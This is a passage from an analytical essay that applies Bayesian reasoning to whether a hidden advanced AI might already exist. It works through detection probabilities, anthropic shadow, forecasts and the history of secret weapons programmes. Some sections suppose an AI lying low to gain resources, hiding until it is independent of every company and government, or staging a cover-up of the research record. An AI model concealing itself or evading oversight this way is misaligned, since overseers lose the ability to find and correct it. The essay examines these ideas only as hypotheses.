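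The fan has what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage", and the friend lacks it. Roughly, a person has coverage of a subject if their sources would find out the important facts about it and pass them on. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses this idea to distinguish between good and bad inferences from silence.

A hidden AI becomes publicly known only if it leaves a trace, somebody recognises what the trace means, that person speaks up, and others believe them. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 90%, 60%, 50% and 80%. With these invented figures, the probability d that all four happen is about 22%, and silence lowers a 10% prior only to 8%. Considering only the traces would put d at 90% and lower the prior to 1.1%. Arguments that an advanced AI "could not be hidden" are often based only on the first step.

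In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer doubts that probability explains inferences from missing evidence. On the view Brewer criticises, missing evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find it. Yet scientists who study the distant past routinely use missing evidence, even though they seldom have such expectations. Brewer instead justifies appeals to absence on pragmatic grounds, because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions tied up with the main one.

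This is a good objection to a rule that requires high expectations, but the law of likelihood doesn't require them. A low expectation just makes the evidence weak. Brewer's practical point is still useful. Someone who treats silence as evidence against a hidden AI should check the assumptions behind d, such as whether an engineer who noticed an unexplained computing job would report it.

Outsiders may also have observed more than silence. Suppose that nobody has exposed a secret project in some country, but its best AI researchers all stopped publishing three years ago. If d, the chance that a secret project would have been exposed by now, is 50%, the lack of exposure halves the odds that one exists. If the researchers were three times as likely to stop publishing with a secret project as without one, independently of exposure, their stopping triples the odds. Together, the two observations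 multiply the odds by 1.5, raising a 10% prior to 14% despite the lack of exposure.

### Combining detection channels

A hidden AI could be discovered through several channels, such as satellite images, purchase records, a leak by an employee or the AI's own behaviour. If four channels each have an independent 50% chance of revealing it, the probability that all four will fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The combined probability of detection, d, is then almost 94%.

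Independence matters a great deal to this result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single cause defeats all four channels. A government might silence the press and its own staff while disguising the site, or the AI might need so little hardware that nobody thinks to look for it. In the other 80% of cases the channels work independently as before. The miss probability is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25

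The channels now miss 25% of hidden AIs, four times as many as before. Adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps, because the miss probability can't fall below 20%. A fifth channel would reduce it from 25% to 22.5%, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to 15.6%.

The channels can also be correlated without a single cause that defeats them all, because some hidden AIs are harder to find than others. Suppose that each channel has a 90% chance of detecting an easy AI and a 10% chance of detecting a hard one, and that half of hidden AIs are easy and half are hard. Each channel catches 50% overall, but the four together miss 33%. A hidden AI that has escaped the first channel is probably a hard one, so the second channel has only an 18% chance of catching it.

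These cases compare as follows, with a prior of 10%, no false alarms, and invented figures throughout:

| Detection channels | Miss probability | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 6.25% | 0.7% |
| Four channels, 20% chance of a common failure | 25% | 2.7% |
| Ten channels, 20% chance of a common failure | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Four channels, half of hidden AIs hard to find | 33% | 3.5% |

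Correlation between detection channels can also help the searchers. A project that spreads its computers over ten small sites is harder to spot from above but needs more guards, electricians and landlords, any of whom might talk. When hiding from one channel increases exposure to another, the probability that both miss the project can be lower than the product of their separate miss probabilities.

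Shared blind spots are the greater worry, because people tend to build detection methods around the same assumptions about what a hidden AI would look like. If every method is designed to detect an enormous data centre, finding nothing is strong evidence against a hidden AI that needs one, but almost no evidence against an AI that runs on rented machines.

### An AI that hides perfectly

If a hidden AI is certain to leave no recognisable evidence, d is zero. If there are also no false alarms, the absence of evidence is certain whether or not the AI exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the odds between a perfectly hidden AI and no hidden AI remain at their prior value.

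Suppose the careful AI in the earlier example, with its 2% prior, hides perfectly, while the careless version still has a prior of 8% and a d of 90%. After silence, the total probability of a hidden AI is 3.0%. As the silence continues, the total approaches 2.2% but can't fall below it, because only the perfectly hidden AI remains possible. Its probability ends up slightly above its 2% prior because the careless version has been ruled out. Further searching would then be pointless, and the only remaining question would be whether 2% was a sensible prior.

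*14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?* suggests that an AI might stay hidden until it has secured its independence from every company and government. It concludes that the absence of traces means "only that there are no traces". That would be true if the AI were certain to leave none. But the essay says that running a large model across millions of phones and televisions would make them hot and slow, and that their owners would start asking questions. If so, d for that route is well above zero, and the absence of such overheating is evidence against an AI hiding that way. The essay also argues that a far more intelligent AI could find routes nobody has imagined. This is possible, but an AI that cannot be caught is a different hypothesis and needs its own prior.

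In one online forum exchange, a participant suggested that an AI might already exist and be lying low because this was a better way to gain resources. Another replied that its developers would probably know about it, so some cover-up would be needed from the start. If the AI had a lead of several years, rival laboratories would reach the same result from the published research unless something stopped them. Keeping the secret would then require a superintelligent cover-up that staged a whole field's worth of fruitless research. The reply added that an AI able to do that could just as well place us in the 1800s.

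The remark about the 1800s identifies a real weakness in the hypothesis. People take the idea of a hidden AI seriously because of public evidence, such as published papers, benchmark scores and the rapid improvement of commercial models. If an AI can fabricate the research record, this evidence can't be trusted, and it no longer gives a reason to think that such a powerful AI could exist by now. The hypothesis is then one of countless others that fit every possible observation, including the hypothesis that the calendar is false, and the evidence doesn't favour it over the rest. Whatever prior probability a person gives to wholesale deception has to be divided among all of them.

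The reply is much weaker against a recent AI. A model that finished training last week can stay secret without superhuman deception if a few dozen employees say nothing, since rivals have had no time to repeat the work. Its d is low because little time has passed, and the standard calculation already accounts for that. The longer an AI is supposed to have stayed hidden, the more it must have done to avoid detection, so its prior must be lower.

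An AI could also escape notice by doing very little. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) want to make powerful AI safer by penalising it for changing the world, so that an AI told to filter spam would not shut down the internet to do so. They consider undetectability as a possible definition of low impact, using the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. If nobody today can tell from all the surviving evidence whether this person existed, they probably had very little effect on the world.

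The formal version uses the same likelihood ratios as the silence formula. In it, an ideal reasoner receives random pieces of data about the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on, and compares the hypothesis that somebody switched the AI on with the hypothesis that nobody did. The measure is the share of all the data the reasoner needs before one hypothesis is expected to make the data more than ten times as probable as the other. A small sample is enough to detect an AI that reshapes the world, because it leaves traces everywhere, but detecting one that changes almost nothing might take nearly all the data or be impossible.

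This standard is far stricter than escaping the notice of journalists and spies. A secret codebreaking AI might decide a war while the public credited the generals. It would count as hidden even though an ideal reasoner could detect it easily, so "undetected so far" does not imply "low impact". An AI that is undetectable in the strict sense can also have large consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein describe one that happens to swing a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. They still want to count its impact as low, because any number of trivial things could have had the same effect and nobody could have predicted the result.

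Their idea does clarify that the prior for a perfectly hidden AI has to cover two cases. Either the AI has large effects and disguises all of them, which requires extraordinary skill, or it has almost no effects. In the second case, we still have to explain why its owners keep paying for it, or why an AI with no owner would use its abilities so little.

### Whether our survival filters the evidence

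Another argument for discounting the absence of evidence is that only living people can observe it. If a hidden AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to report it, so survivors will always find that no hidden AI has ended the world, however dangerous such AIs are.

The argument comes from the study of natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record leads people to underestimate catastrophes that would have prevented their own existence. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has probability P in some past period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

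PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, survivors would infer from their past that the chance of the catastrophe was 1/11, or 9.1%. The true chance is 5.5 times that. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to end humanity.

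For hidden AI, the filter applies only to outcomes that leave no observers. If an AI had transformed the world and left people alive to notice, they would have evidence of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% prior probability that somebody has built a hidden AI by now. Suppose also that such an AI would have a 50% chance of having already ended the world, a 30% chance of having been safely exposed, and a 20% chance of still being hidden. Someone who treats survival only as a precondition for asking the question will keep the 10% prior and consider only the outcomes with survivors. The AI is still hidden in 40% of those, so the posterior is 4.3%. If survival counts as evidence instead, the 10% is multiplied by 20%, which gives a posterior of 2.2% after renormalizing.

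The dispute over which method to use matters more to people who think hidden AIs are deadlier, because the two estimates can then be much further apart. If 99% of hidden AIs would have ended the world, and the remaining 1% are split between exposed and hidden in the same proportions as before, the first method still gives 4.3% but the second gives 0.04%.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival should count as evidence. He accepts that, once people take their survival as given, the record contains fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. In the first AI example, survival lowers the probability from 10% to 5.3%, and silence then lowers it to 2.2%. The 4.3% figure leaves out the update on survival.

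Much of the argument's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish gives her no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas points out that this depends on how she got the net. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but in the second she has evidence about them. So an observation isn't worthless merely because she could not have observed anything else.

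Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She could have seen Earth destroyed and did not, so she should lower her estimate of how often fatal disasters occur there. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for this to affect their estimates of the danger.

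*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one with one bullet and the other with five, then fires once and survives. The player could not have observed their own death, but should still be 83% confident that they picked the safer gun.

This reasoning is hard to fault if there is only one world. It is less secure if there are many, because some will contain survivors even if hidden AIs are usually fatal, and philosophers disagree about what survivors should infer from their survival. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the supposed bias then depends on the choice of reference class, the set of observers among whom people count themselves. It also finds that the bias disappears under the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more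 observers. A conclusion that depends on such an arbitrary choice is a poor reason to discard ordinary evidence. Survival should therefore count against hidden AIs that would have ended the world. The silence formula can include that outcome in d, because it is another way the present silence would not have occurred.

### Rumours, leaks and hype

Most of the evidence that people cite for a hidden AI consists of rumours, anonymous posts and hints from company executives. Suppose that a rumour of a secret breakthrough has a 60% chance of appearing in a given year if there is a hidden AI and a 40% chance if there is not. Hearing one multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1.5, which raises a 10% prior to 14.3%. A year without one multiplies the odds by two thirds, which lowers the prior to 6.9%. The overall chance of a rumour is 42%, so the average of the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities,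 is still 10%, and people who follow rumours should not expect to become more convinced on average.

Frequent false reports make a true report much less useful. If a credible report has a 50% chance of appearing when a hidden AI exists and a 1% chance when none does, seeing one raises a 10% prior to 85%. If false reports are ten times as common, it raises the prior only to 36%. Forgeries and exaggerations barely weaken the evidence that the absence of reports provides against a hidden AI, but they could easily lead people to dismiss a genuine leak.

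Repetition can make a rumour seem like stronger evidence than it is. Ten independent rumours, each 1.5 times as likely if there is a hidden AI, would multiply the odds by 58 and raise a 10% prior to 87%. If nine of them repeat the first, the probability should rise only to 14.3%. It is often impossible to tell whether online rumours are independent or repeated.

A company raising money benefits from hinting at a remarkable secret model, whether or not it has one. If it would give the same hints in either case, they have a likelihood ratio of one, however confident they sound. A hint is informative when the company would be hurt if it were false, for instance because the company makes it in a legal filing or promises a demonstration by a fixed date.

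Some supposed signs of a hidden AI fail as evidence because people would also count the opposite observation as a sign. *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?* mentions the speculation that a hidden machine mind makes foolish mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to look less capable than it is. If such mistakes are evidence for a hidden mind, then correct answers must be evidence against one. Yet people who suspect a hidden mind would be more likely to take a sudden run of brilliant answers as confirmation. Ordinary limitations also explain the mistakes well, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

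Others have proposed looking for anonymous investors with improbably good records, on the theory that a hidden AI would trade to fund itself. But among a million traders with a 50% chance of beating the market each year, about 977 will beat it ten years in a row by luck. Finding such a trader is almost certain with or without a hidden AI, so it provides almost no evidence of one. An anonymous account that announced its trades in advance and won every time would be much harder to explain by luck, although a human with inside information could do the same.

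## Priors from ignorance and from AI forecasts

The silence formula needs a prior from elsewhere. With a d of 90%, a prior of 10% gives a posterior of about 1%, and a prior of 50% gives about 9%. Some people try to derive the prior from ignorance alone, by treating the possibilities as equally likely. Others base it on forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

### Why "it exists or it doesn't, so 50%" fails

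The argument for 50% relies on the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, alternatives are equally probable for someone who knows of no reason to favour one over another. A hidden AI either exists or does not, so a person with no information should apparently put the probability that it exists at 50%.

Keynes saw that the rule leads to contradictions. Norton retells Keynes's simplest example in *Problems for Probability*, a book whose cover nobody has seen. The cover is either red or not red, so the probability of red is 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% each for black and blue, and the three add up to 150%.

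People with the same information can also reach different probabilities for a hidden AI by dividing the possibilities differently. Someone who treats "none", "an unreleased model", "a secret project" and "an unsupervised system" as four equally likely, exclusive cases gets 75%. Someone who treats the last three as independent yes-or-no questions, each at 50%, gets 87.5% for at least one. Splitting the probability equally among "nobody tried", "somebody tried and failed" and "somebody succeeded" gives 33%.

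Keynes tried to repair the rule by allowing it only for a finite list of alternatives that can't be split further, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*. The restricted rule works for the faces of a die. It excludes the 50% argument, since "a hidden AI exists" and "none exists" both split into many cases. But it doesn't provide a better number, because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting.

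Norton adds that some quantities can always be divided more finely, and that spreading the probability evenly over a range doesn't help. Light can be described by wavelength or by frequency, and a distribution that is even over one is uneven over the other. The creation rate of hidden AIs has the same problem. Suppose we know only that the rate is between 0.1 and 1 a year, so the average gap between creations is between one and ten years. A rate below 0.2 a year means an average gap longer than five years. The probability of this is 11% if all rates are equally likely, but 56% if all gaps are equally likely.

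Norton concludes that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance, because a completely ignorant person should give the same support to "red", to "black" and to "red or black", and no probability distribution can do that. This is persuasive about complete ignorance, but few people are completely ignorant about hidden AIs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* questions whether the case of no evidence ever arises outside artificial examples. Even for a coin, people know some physics and have seen coins land. A 50% prior for a hidden AI ignores that people roughly know what the best public systems can do, what those systems cost and who could afford them.

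Deliberately starting at 50% can still be useful for testing whether the evidence is strong enough to bring down a high starting probability, but the 50% is not itself an estimate.

### A formal metric that starts at 50%

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, wanted to replace opinions about general AI with a measurement. They listed nine abilities, including learning, creativity and proactivity, and gave each an indifferent prior of 50% because no theorem or law of nature rules it out. They then updated these probabilities on seven milestones, including the chess computer Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the victories of AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Go.

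Each update multiplies the odds. For learning, the odds start even and rise to 9 to 1 after a program taught itself an Atari game, to 51 to 1 after AlphaGo and to 969 to 1 after AlphaZero, a probability of 99.9%. Proactivity and overcoming apparent contradictions stay at 50% because the paper has no evidence for them. The probabilities for the nine abilities average 83%, and Lara and colleagues conclude that this is the chance of general AI coming true.

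The likelihood ratio requires an estimate of how probable each milestone would have been if general AI were never going to arrive. A company can build a superb Go program whether or not general AI will ever arrive, so the ratio might be close to one. Lara and colleagues give the correct formula, but they assign each milestone a single probability for each ability and never estimate how probable it would be if general AI never arrived. They also count AlphaGo and AlphaZero as separate pieces of evidence, although the same company built both with related methods.

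Averaging the nine probabilities is another mistake. If general AI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives 14%. The average also depends on how somebody chose to divide up intelligence, which is the same problem as with the book's colour. It would be 93% without the two abilities that have no evidence, and 67% with nine more abilities like those two.

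The 83% in the "formal metric" paper by Lara and colleagues is the probability that general AI will arrive at some unspecified time, not that it exists now, so it can't serve as a prior here. Lara and colleagues also hold that such an AI would be impossible to keep secret, citing a proverb that a secret shared by three people is no secret. That amounts to setting d at 100%. If there are also no false alarms, silence would reduce the probability of a hidden general AI to zero, whatever the prior.

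### Laplace's rule and Davidson's alternative

A better approach would use the record of past attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed a fixed but unknown daily chance, treated every value from zero to one as equally likely, and arrived at the rule of succession:

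P(sunrise tomorrow) = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession is equivalent to assuming that the observer had already seen one success and one failure before the count began. If something has failed to happen N times, thechance that it happens next time is 1/(N + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to general AI before explaining why it is unsuitable. If research began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and each year counts as one trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The figures also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year chance from 1956 is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

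Both faults come from treating every possible chance of success as equally likely. The forum discussion *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that a uniform distribution over probabilities is not uniform over odds, so the choice of scale is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modified rule for events observed over a period of time.

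Davidson kept Laplace's method of updating but replaced its starting point. The user chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures:

P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

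Laplace's rule is the case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson chose it by comparing general AI with other ambitious goals. One comparison used 11 technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on 1/300 a year, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. At 1/300 a year, the chance of general AI between the end of 2020 and 2036 is 4%. It rises to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and to 15% if a trial is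 a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Davidson combined the three and gave a 10% probability to general AI being unachievable, which Laplace's rule doesn't allow for because it makes eventual success certain. His central estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

These figures are now out of date. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems were to the goal, because he wanted a starting point that others could update. By late 2026 that evidence far outweighs the count of years without success. The method is still worth examining because anyone who reasons "people have tried for 70 years and nobody has done it" is using some version of it.

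### When a failure is only a silence

Davidson counts each of 64 years as a failure to build general AI. That is fair for a forecast of public general AI. But if hidden AIs are possible, people have observed only that no general AI came to light in those years, and somebody could have built one and kept it secret.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/10, with one virtual success, and a successful project has a 50% chance of coming to light within the year. As in the earlier example with a 10% prior, no AI has come to light in 950 of 1,000 worlds after one year, and 5.3% of those 950 contain a hidden AI. Davidson's method would treat all 950 as failures and put the probability of a hidden AI at zero.

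The estimated chance of a creation in the second year also changes. After a true failure, it falls from 10% to 1/11, or 9.1%. After an unseen success, it should rise to 2/11, because the success suggests that the task is easier than expected. The average over the 950 silent worlds is 9.6%, so a silent year lowers the estimate by less than a known failure does. If d were zero, the estimate would stay at 10% however many silent years went by.

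The same correction works on Davidson's own numbers. With one virtual success, the probability that somebody has succeeded within n trials, before counting any silence, is n/(N + n − 1). For N = 300 and n = 64 this is 17.6%. Here d is the chance that a general AI created at some point in those 64 years would have come to light by the end of 2020. The silence formula, with no false alarms, then gives these probabilities that a hidden general AI existed at that date:

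| First-trial probability | Created by end of 2020, before counting silence | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98.5% | 97% | 86% | 39% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 24% | 6.1% | 0.64% |
| 1/300 | 17.6% | 9.7% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 1/1000 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 0.64% | 0.06% |

None of these percentages is Davidson's, because he assumed throughout that general AI had not been built. The top row shows why that assumption matters so much. Laplace's rule starts with an absurdly high 50% chance of success on the first trial, and 64 known failures normally correct most of that error. If we know only that no success was detected, the estimate stays too high. Even with a d of 99%, the rule gives a 39% chance that a hidden general AI existed in 2020.

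Davidson's range for the first-trial probability is much more sensible, but it also gives misleading results here. With one-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, his model gives a 3.2% chance that somebody created general AI between 1957 and 1966, and a 2.3% chance for 2011 to 2020. Nobody thinks a computer from the early 1960s was more likely to run general AI than one from the late 2010s. The error is harmless in a forecast, which sets the probability of past success to zero. But in an estimate of what might already exist, it inflates the prior by adding probability from decades when success was practically impossible.

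Counting trials by computing power would move most of the probability into recent years. That would be more realistic but would lower d, since a recently created AI has had less time to be detected.

### What a forecast says about today

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive gives the probability that it will have arrived by each year, so the value for the current year is the probability that it already exists. Forecasters rarely describe their work this way, but anyone who gave a 10% chance of general AI by 2022 had to decide in 2023 how much of that 10% to keep as the probability that it had arrived undetected.

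*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about 550 people, mostly AI researchers and conference participants, when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning an AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of these, 170 answered. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Linear interpolation between the first two dates gives a 19% chance of arrival by 2026. If no public system met the definition, and a hidden one had a 90% chance of being discovered, the lack of any discovery would lower the probability that one exists to 2.3%.

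Even the 19% depends on which average is used. A few very late answers pushed the mean date for a 10% chance out to 2036, so using the means would put the chance of arrival by 2026 below 10%.

The respondents were probably not thinking about hidden systems. They were asked when such an AI would "exist", which, read literally, includes secret ones, but they could not choose a year before 2012. Müller and Bostrom also report a poll from a 2006 conference that did offer the present as an option, though for a different milestone. Asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 5 of 89 respondents chose "today".

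In 2022, after the research group AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers about the same kind of milestone, a reader asked whether respondents could express the probability that such an AI already existed. Someone who had worked on the survey, speaking personally, replied that there was no particular place for it. Respondents could in principle account for it in their date for a 50% chance, but probably few had given the idea any real weight. The survey team did not believe that such an AI existed, and its analysis sometimes assumed that none did. A forecast made on that assumption sets the probability of a hidden AI to zero, so it can't serve as evidence that the probability is low.

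Current forecasts are for much earlier dates, which makes the question more pressing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's revised forecast of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

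Suppose the chance of this stronger AI before 2028 is 50%, spread evenly from the day of the forecast to the end of 2027. About 3% would then fall before early December 2026. The true share is probably smaller, because the forecasters expect the AI researcher to come first and to speed up the rest. One of their methods gives a median date of February 2027 for the AI researcher, but it largely excludes the possibility that this milestone has already passed. The method keeps only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and a laboratory that already had such a researcher would presumably be going faster.

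The definition of the AI researcher also doesn't require a public release, so a company could knowingly meet it while its customers used something weaker. The probability that a milestone has been reached but not disclosed is the probability that it was reached within the usual period of secrecy. If the stronger AI's 50% were spread evenly as above and companies kept such systems secret for three months, the chance that one existed undisclosed at any given moment in mid-2027 would be about 11%. The chance would be lower if companies announced their results sooner. For most of the period of secrecy, outsiders would at least know which companies to suspect.

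This reasoning applies mainly to the leading known laboratories. The main evidence for the November forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how fast the AI company Anthropic was making progress. That estimate gives little information about a ministry or company that outsiders have never heard of. A secret project could have such an AI first only if it had overtaken the leading known laboratories, and the probability of that has to be estimated separately.

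A prior borrowed from forecasts can also change quickly. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely moved. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. His model gave a probability below 4% to the speed-up that the forecasters inferred from METR's report less than three months later, so a prior taken from the August forecast would have needed replacing by Christmas.

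Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months and found that AI experts, the general public and especially superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) had expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When the forecast probability rises steeply, a small error in timing makes a large difference. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of advanced AI by the end of this year and 10% by the end of next year, but usually predicts advances a year too late, the better figure for this year is 10%.

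### What a hypothesis pays for secrecy

Simplicity is another source of priors. Most people feel that an elaborate story about a hidden AI deserves less belief than a simple one. Probability theory partly supports this intuition, because adding an assumption to a story can never make it more probable.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 4% chance that some state has built an AI stronger than any public one, and a 50% chance that such a project would still be secret. The chance that a secret one exists is then 2%. If there is only a 10% chance that a project kept secret from outsiders is also unknown to its own government's leaders, the chance of a project hidden from both is 0.2%. If there is a 1% chance that, in such a case, the AI itself arranged the concealment, the full story has a probability of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Someone who finds the full story gripping may forget that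 it is a thousandth as probable as the existence of a secret project.

How much an assumption lowers the probability of a hypothesis depends on the assumption's conditional probability, so counting assumptions is a poor substitute for estimating those probabilities. Assuming secrecy lowers the probability only a little for a codebreaking agency that classifies everything it does, but a great deal for a university group whose members need publications to get jobs. The hypothesis that a laboratory has finished training a model and not yet released it also assumes secrecy, yet it is true much of the time.

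Some theorists have tried to define simplicity exactly. The universal distribution, which *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* mentions as an alternative to Laplace's even spread, weights each hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. Each extra bit halves the weight. No procedure can calculate these weights in general, and they depend on the programming language. If describing an organisation that keeps secrets takes ten more bits in one language than in another, the prior for a hidden AI differs by a factor of 1,024, which is as large as most of the disagreements a prior is supposed to settle.

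Simplicity does not automatically favour the view that no hidden AI exists, because that view makes a claim about every laboratory, ministry and private group in the world. If 20 organisations each had an independent 2% chance of having one, the chance that at least one did would be 33%, even though any given organisation probably would not.

A prior used in the silence formula should cover only whether somebody has built the AI. The formula already accounts for secrecy through the miss probability, 1 − d, so including secrecy in the prior would count it twice.

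## Base rates from past secret programmes

The detection probability d for a hidden AI can also be estimated from how long past secret programmes stayed secret. It should be high if they usually came to light within a year, and low if they usually stayed secret for decades. But anyone making this estimate first has to decide which past programmes resemble a hidden AI.

### One event, several frequencies

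Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. The frequency might be 50% among smokers and 85% among marathon runners (both figures invented), and the insurer may have only a dozen records of men who do both. This is an example of the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people can classify one event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. The problem is best known as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that versions of it also affect rival definitions, including probability as degree of belief. Someone who describes their estimate for a hidden AI as a personal judgement still has to choose which past cases to learn from.

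Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the reference class problem for one individual from the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once. Statistical tools can ease only the second. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions against deaths, but an estimate of the probability that a hidden AI exists can't be checked this way because there is only one world to observe.

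If a military laboratory secretly trained a large AI model, the project would belong to at least three reference classes: secret weapons programmes, secret scientific advances, and large commercial technologies. It would belong to the third because it would probably use the same kinds of chips and methods as AI companies.

### How long some well-known secrets lasted

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, began in 1942 and employed about 129,000 people at its peak in 1944. The public learned of it on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman had received a full briefing only that April, after he became president. By then Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on the work for years. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*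 (2005), people associated with the American programme gave the Soviet Union its general outlines and many sensitive technical details. The project therefore counts as "undetected" only if the term means unknown to the public rather than to rival states.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the same ambiguity over a longer period. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and the following year it began to set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions in 1980, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in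 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Counting from 1973, the programme stayed secret for seven years if a rival government's public suspicion counts as detection, 16 if detection requires an insider's testimony, and 19 if it requires an official admission.

Iraq's calutrons stayed hidden for about 12 years, although an outsider concluded near the start that Iraq wanted them. A calutron uses powerful magnets to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need. American engineers used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb, and the details had been public since the 1950s. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) recounts how an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, in 1979 and asked how an unusual magnet was built. The physicist in charge of the magnet thought the visit unimportant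 because the information was already published. Andre Gsponer, who worked on the same experiment, concluded that Iraq wanted calutrons for a bomb. He left CERN to work on disarmament and mentioned Iraq in a document for a 1980 treaty conference. Few people took any interest, and experts warned him that talking about it was dangerous, so he stopped mentioning Iraq in public. In 1991, after the Gulf War, he saw photographs of the calutrons.

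By 1980 the physicist Gsponer had inferred Iraq's programme from a visitor's questions and spoken up, but it took another 11 years for the programme to be generally believed. This account comes partly from Gsponer himself, and people retell it because he was right. Nobody keeps a list of the physicists who drew equally alarming conclusions from similar evidence and were wrong. Erkman and colleagues also argue that Western governments must have known and found it useful not to act. Since one physicist worked it out, intelligence agencies could have too, but this is weak evidence that they did.

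Public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, was a much smaller secret. James Ellis had the idea in 1970 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, until December 1997, but its lead lasted only about six, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea from Stanford in 1976. The six-year lead is the relevant figure under a relative threshold, and the 27 years of secrecy are the relevant figure under an absolute one.

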